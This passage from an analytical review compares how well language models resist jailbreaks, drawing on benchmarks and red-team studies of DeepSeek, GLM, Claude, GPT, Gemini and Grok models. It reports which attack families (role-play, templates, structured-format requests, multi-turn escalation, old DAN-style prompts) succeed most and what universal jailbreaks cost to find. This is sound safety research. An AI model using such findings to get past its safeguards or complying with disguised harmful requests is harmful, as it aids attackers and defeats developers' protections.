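Both accounts can be correct, because CAISI's 30 requests all had an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits without stating such a purpose. A jailbreak that hides the purpose of a request would therefore be very effective against such a model. Good resistance to well-known jailbreak prompts is weak evidence of how a model will respond to requests that look legitimate.

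Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic, a competitor. The researchers again tried the same attacks on other models, though only on their own company's Claude models, where the attacks did not succeed with safeguards on. They were also comparing a model that Z.ai had released, in their words, "without meaningful safeguards" with models behind a full set of them, so the result is better evidence of how the two products differ than of how each company trains its models to refuse.

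CAISI and Anthropic used different attacks and tasks, so their results don't show that Z.ai's safeguards got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A fair comparison would test both models with the same attacks and tasks.

### Catalogues of old prompts

Most known prompts stop working as a developer releases new models, at least at Anthropic. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests its whole catalogue on each new model at release. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

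Hall calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, soon after its release, which cut the testing short. Hall gives no total for the catalogue, so we can't turn the counts into rates. 0DIN sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, which gives it an interest in showing that old attacks still matter.

Part of the fall may come from how such a catalogue grows, since people submit prompts that worked on an existing model. If two models are equally robust and each is vulnerable to a random 10% of all possible prompts, a catalogue of 200 prompts that broke the first would contain only about 20 that break the second, so the second would look ten times safer. Real models share more vulnerabilities than this, especially within a family, but the bias always favours the newer model. The improvement in Fable 5 is still probably real, because the red-team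 study that compared it with Opus 4.8 under matched attacks also found a marked gain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes similar progress elsewhere, in models whose resistance rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

Hall's figures cover only Claude. They show that prompts stop working on later models from the same developer, the part of the claim that FAR.AI's test left out, but not whether those prompts still work on other developers' models.

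A much smaller project has tested both halves on very few cases. Jailbreak Archaeology, by the research programme Failure First, consists of 64 attack scenarios based on techniques from 2022 to 2025. Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt* reports that, in the pilot, DAN-style prompts failed in all five attempts on Meta's small Llama 3.2 but worked in three of five on a DeepSeek-R1 model with only 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave no harmful help in any of the 64 scenarios.

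These results come close to the full pattern, since DAN prompts worked very well on ChatGPT in 2023, fail on a recent OpenAI model, and in some cases still work on another company's model. But if three successes were spread at random across the ten attempts on the two small models, all three would fall on the same model one time in six. Five failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model resists these prompts, because a model that gave in to 45% of them would still resist five in a row about 5% of the time. The DeepSeek model's answer to one DAN prompt was also vague and largely inaccurate, so the model complied but lacked the ability to help.

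Failure First presents its own scoring as the most important finding. It first used a program that looks for keywords, then had language models review the answers:

| Model | Scenarios | Success rate by keywords | Success rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 25 | 80% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | 32% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | 64 | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 34% | About 0% |

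The keyword program misclassified long, orderly refusals as help. It also misclassified harmful answers as refusals when the model supplied the content and then said it refused. Keywords alone made GPT-5.2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3.2, but the review found Llama 3.2 more vulnerable.

Claude reviewed Llama's answers and Gemini reviewed the DeepSeek model's, so some of the difference between the two models' reviewed figures could come from the reviewers. The project later extended the tests to eight models. Failure First's *Capability Does Not Imply Safety* corrects an earlier success rate of 85.7% for Llama 3.3 70B that was based on seven cases.

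### Why a replay fails or succeeds

A successful replay is easier to interpret than a failed one. When the old prompt worked on V4-Pro through DeepSeek's interface, every safeguard between the user and the answer had failed. A failed replay could have several causes, and the archaeology project found three. Anthropic's filters blocked 18 of the 64 scenarios before Claude could respond, so those results are not evidence about Claude's training. GPT-5.2 decoded the encoded requests and refused them, which is what good safety training should produce. In seven of ten cases, the two small models could not decode such requests and invented a harmless message instead.

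The small models' inability to read the encoding is weak protection. A more capable later version might read it and comply with the same prompt, even if its developer has not weakened its safety training.

If a known prompt fails on a new model, the underlying weakness may still be there, and an edited version of the prompt may work. Some edited prompts did work on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

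Researchers also cannot tell from a successful replay what went wrong in training. V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, so it had some protection. DeepSeek may never have trained it on the V3.2 prompt or others like it. Or it may have done so, but later training undid the effect, much as OLMo 3 became easier to fool in its final stages of training. Or the company may have improved the safety training in ways that did not help against this kind of prompt. All three explanations would lead to the same result in the finished model, which is the only version Struppek and colleagues tested. To tell them apart, a researcher would need DeepSeek's training data or copies of the model from successive stages of training.

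## One set of attacks run against many models

When a prompt works on one model and fails on another, the two models may differ only on that prompt. Benchmarks that run the same collection of attacks on many models give a more general picture. They show large differences in robustness, but the rankings depend heavily on the choice of attacks. An old public prompt completely jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet in one benchmark the model behaved better under attack than when it was not attacked.

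### Early comparisons

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. According to *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), it covers 510 harmful behaviours and 33 models, and all its attacks are single messages. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models in a family were no harder to break than smaller ones, but that some families were considerably harder to break than others. This suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than model size.

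In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's new R1 model and five American models by running an automated jailbreaking algorithm on 50 HarmBench requests. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that the algorithm succeeded on every request with R1 and on 26% with OpenAI's o1. The rates for Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 36% to 96%.

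The attacks succeeded on all 50 requests against R1, and this 100% figure drew the attention. They succeeded on 48 (96%) against the weakest of the other models, only two fewer. Against o1, they succeeded on 37 fewer than against R1, a difference far too large to be chance.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods may have damaged the model's safety mechanisms. The test can't confirm this, because the six models differed in many ways besides training. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers believe models need outside protection.

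SecurityWeek adds that several security firms had found R1 susceptible to long-known jailbreak methods that other models' developers had already addressed. This is almost exactly the claim that patched prompts keep working elsewhere, but the article gives no before-and-after results for any prompt, so it reports the pattern without demonstrating it.

### Eight open-weight models under eleven attacks

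The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 also measures how each model behaves without an attack, because Maple and colleagues put the same harmful requests to each model directly and then inside jailbreaks. MLCommons is an industry consortium that plans to offer benchmarking as a service. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm helped write the paper, and Google made two of the eight models tested.

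The team chose eight popular open-weight chat models based on recent downloads, with at most one model per developer in each size class. The three small models are Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. All eight ran on the servers of Together AI, a hosting company.

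To choose the requests, the team tried about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 models. It kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely and ranked them by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 from the top 75 in each of 11 categories of harm, for a total of 264 requests. This leaves out requests that nearly every model refuses, which are the ones where a jailbreak could increase unsafe answers the most.

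The attacks came from published research, practitioners and community submissions. Each was a single text message, and the attacker could see and change only that message. The team prepared twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because its judge could not handle the twelfth. It keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers can't train their models to pass the test.

A group of language models judged the answers on two scales from 0 to 2. One scale measures whether an answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer can count as unsafe because it condones a crime, even if it doesn't help anyone commit it.

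The Resilience Gap compares the two conditions:

Resilience Gap = NVR<sub>baseline</sub> − NVR<sub>attack</sub>

NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of answers that the judge considers safe, so the gap equals the rise in unsafe answers under attack. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. It varied a great deal by type of harm:

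| Type of request | Unsafe when asked directly | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven types | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

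The models were most reliable on direct requests about violent crime and weapons, but jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers most in these two categories. Under attack, the differences between categories mostly disappeared. The low rates for direct requests are based on few answers, however. The 1.56% for violent crime is three unsafe answers out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

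The type of attack mattered more than the type of harm. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small wording changes each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the rate with no attack.

The team could not always reproduce the success rates that the attacks' inventors had published. It gives several possible reasons, including different definitions of success and newer models that resist older attacks. Some attacks also work poorly on models other than the one they were tuned on.

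### Small models, large models and negative gaps

The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the mean gap for the five larger ones must have been about (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5, or −0.5 points. The small models therefore account for the entire average rise, and the attacks did not make the larger models less safe on average.

This seems to contradict HarmBench's finding that size makes no difference. But HarmBench compared models of different sizes within families, whereas the small and large models here also differ in developer and generation. The small group also contains Qwen 2.5 7B, which Maple and colleagues had used to choose the settings of their attacks and to generate the prompts for one of them. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated its gap.

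The grouping is also questionable. The paper defines small models as those with up to 31 billion parameters, yet it lists Gemma 4 31B as large. Gemma 4 31B had a negative gap, so moving it to the small group would lower that group's mean gap from 21 points to less than 16. The paper calls the difference between the groups preliminary, which seems right.

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, MLCommons had tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than without it. The later result does not show that models have improved, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

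A model with a negative gap isn't necessarily safe. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 12% of direct requests and 8% of jailbroken ones, and another does so for 1% and 5%. The first has a gap of −4 points and the second a gap of +4, but the second is safer in both conditions. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, but that alone doesn't make it less safe than the three models with negative gaps.

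Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps but say their results can't distinguish between them. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand some of the disguised requests and so answered harmlessly. The second seems unlikely to account for much, because the small models should have had more trouble with the disguises, yet they had the largest positive gaps.

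Another possibility is that the models recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form. GPT-3.5 did this in November 2023, when it refused to add 1 and 1 inside a known jailbreak prompt. Putting harmless requests inside the same eleven attacks would show whether this happened, and the team is considering a similar test for a later version.

Errors by the judge may also have affected the results. On a set of answers people had labelled, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because even if every answer were safe, the judge would have marked 37.9% as unsafe, about twice the 18.65% it actually reported under attack. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than most, perhaps because fewer of them were plain refusals.

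So the published error rates cannot be used to correct the results. If the judge makes more mistakes with long or oddly formatted answers, as the team thinks it may, its errors could also differ between direct and jailbroken requests. A gap of a few points in either direction is therefore weak evidence about any one model, but the 21-point mean for the small models is harder to attribute to judge error.

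### When the attacker can reply

All the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark are single messages, but a real attacker can respond to a refusal. Conley and Chang, who work at Cisco, gave the same 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also ran 6,986 attacks as conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a request, split it into parts, adopt a persona or escalate gradually.

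The attack success rate ranged across models from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. For every type of conversational attack, the rates for the weakest and strongest models were at least 79.51 points apart, so each type succeeded at least 79% of the time on some model and no more than about 20% of the time on another.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
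|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally robust on single prompts, but in conversations, attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4. The ranking can also reverse, as it did for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which was weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all in conversations, 7.89%.

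All three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than against single prompts, and the attack success rate for Nova Lite fell by 34.74 points. An attacker who can send several messages could always stop after one, so if everything else were equal, extra messages could only help. The two tests must have differed in some other way, such as the requests they contained or how the team counted successes. For instance, single prompts worked best for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which are not the harms that most worry safety researchers. The change in a model's rate between the two tests therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much persistence helps an attacker.

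Comparisons between models within each test are more reliable, but the effective sample is smaller than 6,986 attacks. The attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. The attacker also adapted to each model's replies, so the models faced the same methods but different text.

Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks in conversations by 44.83 points, more than three times the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. This result bears directly on the idea that safety fine-tuning explains the differences between models. A business that turns reasoning off to save time or money might not realise that this also makes the model much easier to jailbreak.

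Conley and Chang also cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is. This was true for robustness to fixed attacks, but much less true for robustness to attacks that adapt. A more capable model may therefore do better on a list of old jailbreaks without being much harder for a determined person to break. This could partly explain why the larger models did so well in the MLCommons benchmark. Cisco again has a commercial interest in concluding that single-prompt scores are not enough, but the reversals in its results support that conclusion.

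### Two public rankings

Companies that publish model rankings have started to test models against jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where people disagree about the right answer.

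A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so the index also includes harmless requests about the same subjects. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

A single combined score makes sense for someone choosing a model, but it can hide differences in robustness. Suppose refusals counted for two thirds of an ordinary weighted average. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score about 83. A model that refused 80% and answered 90% would get the same score, even though it complied with harmful requests four times as often. For studying jailbreaks, the refusal rates and the adversarial test results are more useful separately.

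Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. This is a reasonable way to imitate a motivated attacker, which was the company's aim, but as in CAISI's comparisons, filters may account for part of a closed model's lead. The company drew up its list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and its other partners include Cisco and the security company Gray Swan. Some of these partners make models, and others sell protection for them.

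Gray Swan launched its own ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in the same week. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports mainly on the tracker's tests of whether AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, but the tracker also covers jailbreaks. Two of its benchmarks measure how well 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions, so these benchmarks show how well existing attacks work on new models.

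| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Each figure is the chance that a single attempt jailbreaks the model. All are low, but an attempt to get help with chemical weapons was about four times as likely to work on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released at almost the same time.

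The spread was wider in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, where people attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time on GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, 20 would break GPT-6.1 Terra about 6% of the time and Nemotron about 91%. However, contestants chose their own attacks, so the models did not all face the same ones.

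Gray Swan is an AI security company that attracts attention partly by finding weaknesses. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading developers' models.

### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets opposite results

These tests agree that robustness differs widely between models, but their figures measure different things:

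| Test | Models | Attacks | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Pennsylvania, as reported by SecurityWeek | 6 | One automated algorithm, 50 requests | Requests that succeeded | 26% to 100% |
| Maple and colleagues | 8, all open-weight | Eleven published attacks, one message each | Rise in unsafe answers | Below zero for three models; mean of about 21 points for the small ones |
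| Conley and Chang, single prompts | 15, all closed | 2,006 fixed prompts per model | Prompts that succeeded | 2.19% to 64.91% |
| Conley and Chang, conversations | The same 15 | Attacks that adapt to replies | Attacks that succeeded | 7.89% to 88.30% |
| Gray Swan, November competition | 24 | Whatever contestants tried | Attempts that succeeded | 0.3% to 11.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a negative Resilience Gap in the MLCommons benchmark, but Struppek and colleagues' attacks succeeded against it 98% to 100% of the time in every domain they tested.

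Most of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers chose their attacks. Struppek and colleagues wanted to know whether any attack would break V4-Pro. Maple and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on three older models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B) and averaged the results of all eleven attacks.

As with Ubicloud's score for V4-Pro, an average can hide a complete failure. If one of the eleven attacks worked on V4-Pro every time and the other ten never did, its unsafe rate under attack would be 9.1%. The model gave unsafe answers to 12% of direct requests, so its Resilience Gap would be about −3.

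The requests also differed. V4-Pro must have answered some direct requests unsafely in the MLCommons benchmark, because a model can't have a negative gap otherwise. It refused all the direct requests from Struppek and colleagues, but the MLCommons requests also covered subjects such as hate and sexual content, on which models were generally much less strict.

Other differences explain less of the conflict. The MLCommons rules don't let an attacker control the system prompt, but the public prompt that broke V4-Pro worked without that control. The MLCommons judge counts answers that merely condone harm as successful attacks, which should have produced more successes unless the judge missed harmful answers in unusual formats. Filters can't explain the conflict either, since any filters on DeepSeek's own interface would have made the attacks by Struppek and colleagues harder.

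Maple and colleagues are withholding the results for each attack on each model until their judge is accurate enough to support margins of error, so readers cannot yet tell whether any of the eleven attacks came close to defeating V4-Pro entirely.

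## How much time or money it takes to break each model

Attack success rates can hide large differences in how hard models are to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth try. If the tester allows ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times the effort.

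Computer security researchers call the effort needed to breach a system its work factor, and they judge the system by whether a realistic attacker has the time and money to do it. The same approach suits language models, because skilled testers can break nearly all of them. A model that anyone can jailbreak in minutes is much more dangerous than an equally capable one that takes an expert a full day.

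### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often in cooperation with their developers. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its standard is demanding, as the answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures robustness by how long the institute's experts took to find such a jailbreak. Davies, who works there, gave more of these times in his December 2025 talk:

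| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harms compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the older model took only ten minutes to break because the testers already knew of a public attack that worked on it, while the newer one required a novel attack. If nobody had published the first attack, the older model would have taken longer to break without being any better defended. Break times therefore depend partly on which attacks are already public.

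Part of this roughly fortyfold increase could come from a difference between companies rather than from six months of progress. The institute does not name the two models or say whether the same company made both, and recent models from different companies differed about tenfold.

All the times come from one team of experts, and Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". He also says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improved. The team probably achieves more in an hour now than it used to, so the times probably understate how much safeguards have improved. A novice would take far longer on any of these models.

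Comparing different kinds of request within a single model is the most informative, because the company and the model's general ability stay the same. Davies attributes the thirtyfold difference to safeguards that companies built for a narrow set of biological requests. A developer could truthfully report that its model resisted experts for five hours, even if they could have broken its safeguards against most other kinds of harmful request in ten minutes.

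### Whether more capable models are harder to break

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. More capable models resisted slightly better, but the relationship was weak (R² = 0.097).

Knowing a model's GPQA score barely helps predict how robust it is. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, and here GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

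The result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from few models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, ran the attacks on 19 models. If the institute's figure covers the same 19, a correlation at least this strong would appear about one time in five even if capability made no difference. The true correlation could also be as high as 0.67, which would make capability quite a good predictor of robustness. Nearly all the models were close to the frontier, so the data cannot show whether such models are more robust than much weaker ones.

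Comparisons between individual models also suggest that capability alone does not make a model robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve proportionally. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini, so the large benefit Conley and Chang found for Grok 4.1 Fast does not hold for every model.

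### Competition attacks on other models

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held the competition in March and April 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 anonymous models acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk or shopping assistant. They tried to make the agents break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's records. About 1.8 million attempts produced over 62,000 successes, roughly one in 29.

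*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* then reused 4,700 of the successful attacks. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. The figure approached 100% for most models with ten attacks per scenario. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which the attackers had not targeted because neither model was in the competition.

Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on others. One reusable attack got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45%, and Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 33% each. The paper presents it as an example of an attack that works widely, so most attacks probably carry over less well.

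If attacks on robust models carry over best, an attack that a developer patches on a robust model is especially likely to keep working on weaker ones. The competition does not show this, because the paper does not report whether any developer had patched the attacks before the retest. The competition also tested whether agents follow a company's rules, which is broader than whether a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

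### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, such as role-play framings, encodings and follow-up messages, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of popular prompts.

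The parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72. The repeated testing makes it unlikely that a combination qualified by luck.

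| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

(A combination counts here if it was universal in at least one domain.)

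Testing with direct requests alone would not have revealed this gap. The team asked each of the 360 questions ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none.

The prices assume an attacker who picks combinations at random. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, so an expert would usually succeed on the first or second try. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert found no universal combinations for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between the models was wider for the expert than for random picking.

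### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The averages in the table are the money that FAR.AI spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI also made a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one and stops when it turns up:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops any combination that works on fewer than half. Confirming that a surviving combination is reliable takes about 103 requests in total. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer chances than ten different tricks. Outside biology, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

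An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay far more, up to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on how efficient the attacker is. The ranking is more reliable because it stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

The $14,000 figure is harder to interpret because FAR.AI derived it from 1,000 random combinations that all failed. If a share *p* of all combinations works, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations work, and it calculates what searching for something that rare would cost.

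This lower bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and it would have been higher if the team had tried more combinations without success. The second estimate gives the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain where the team found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The "hundredfold" spread that FAR.AI reports compares an estimate for Grok 4.5 with a minimum for the two strongest models, so the true ratio could be much larger.

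A price in dollars also makes a model look more robust if its developer charges more for access. Universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common on Grok 4.5 as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finding one on Gemini cost 4.8 times as much, so testing each combination must have cost more on Gemini. Measuring computation instead of money similarly makes larger models look more robust, because each attempt on them takes more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that an attack using a model's internal calculations needed 20 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one, but the difference in size alone would account for a factor of about 14.

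### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI probably undercounted effective jailbreaks because of errors by its own judge. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every combination's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the measured rate of 75% needed to count. In biology the judge missed a third, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would have been measured at about 67% and left out.

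The misses cannot have been that evenly spread, because ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks on the newer models is weaker evidence than the lack of other jailbreaks. Real protection probably also contributed to the lack of biological ones, since all four companies' systems blocked most direct biological requests before the model could answer.

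*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. The team also left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's replies, although it expects these to work best against the most robust models. The jailbreak method in *For Research Purpose Only* sometimes worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with FAR.AI's result because an attack can succeed occasionally without working on three quarters of a domain.

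The prices cover access to the models but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so a beginner would pay more than $58. A real attacker might also be banned after sending hundreds of harmful requests. But someone who already has a working prompt pays almost nothing. Struppek and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to reuse the public prompt that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In November 2026, FAR.AI's announcement still gave prices for only the four July models, although OpenAI and Google had released newer ones by the end of that month. Gray Swan's success rates cover some of the newer models, but they can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices because a single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

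### A minimum standard built from existing defences

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily found combination of these common attacks can reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use.

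This makes the standard hard to dismiss as unrealistic, since a developer whose model fails cannot argue that nobody knows how to stop the attacks. Passing proves much less, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. It also includes no harmless requests, so it does not penalise excessive refusals.

FAR.AI may be too optimistic about how easily developers can catch up. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report says they can meet the standard "simply by implementing best-practice defenses", but it also says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Even with a competitor's description of a filter, a company can still need months to build one that catches attacks without blocking ordinary users.

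The four models in the main comparison were all flagship products of leading AI companies, so an attacker who gives up on the best-defended one can switch to another flagship. FAR.AI's researchers themselves used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for the test, and they used open-weight models to rate some of those requests because closed models often refused.

### Whether investment explains the gap

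The UK AI Security Institute says the gap between AI systems usually depends on how much effort and resource a company has put into its defences, and FAR.AI gives a similar explanation. Both have worked with developers and seen more than the public can, but neither publishes what any company spent on safeguards or how many people worked on them. Without those figures, the reasoning may become circular, with a robust model taken as proof that its developer tried hard.

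The best evidence for the explanation is that protection is strongest where companies have concentrated their work. The model that took five hours to break for biological misuse took ten minutes for other harms. On Grok, the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for version 4.3 and none for version 4.5, while the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A general improvement between versions would probably have lowered the number in every domain.

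Protection may also differ between domains because harmful requests are easier to block in some than in others. The UK AI Security Institute points out that some dangerous subjects have few harmless uses, so a developer can block them without annoying many customers. Hacking requests are harder to block because they often resemble ordinary security work. Two domains could therefore end up with different levels of protection even if a company spent the same amount on each.

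A company's overall wealth explains little about how hard its model is to break. Google has enormous resources, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second cheapest of the four to break. If investment is the cause, the difficulty depends on how much of it goes into safeguards and whether those safeguards work.

Further training does not reliably make a model harder to jailbreak, as OLMo 3's later stages showed. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to jailbreak Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on half of a set of harmful requests. The attack chose at random among eight well-known tricks, including the old AIM prompt. It needed 52.4 trillion operations after supervised fine-tuning, 40.9 trillion after preference training and 25.7 trillion after a final round of reinforcement learning. All three versions were the same size, so the figures are comparable.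 The finished model took about half as much computation to break as the version after supervised fine-tuning.

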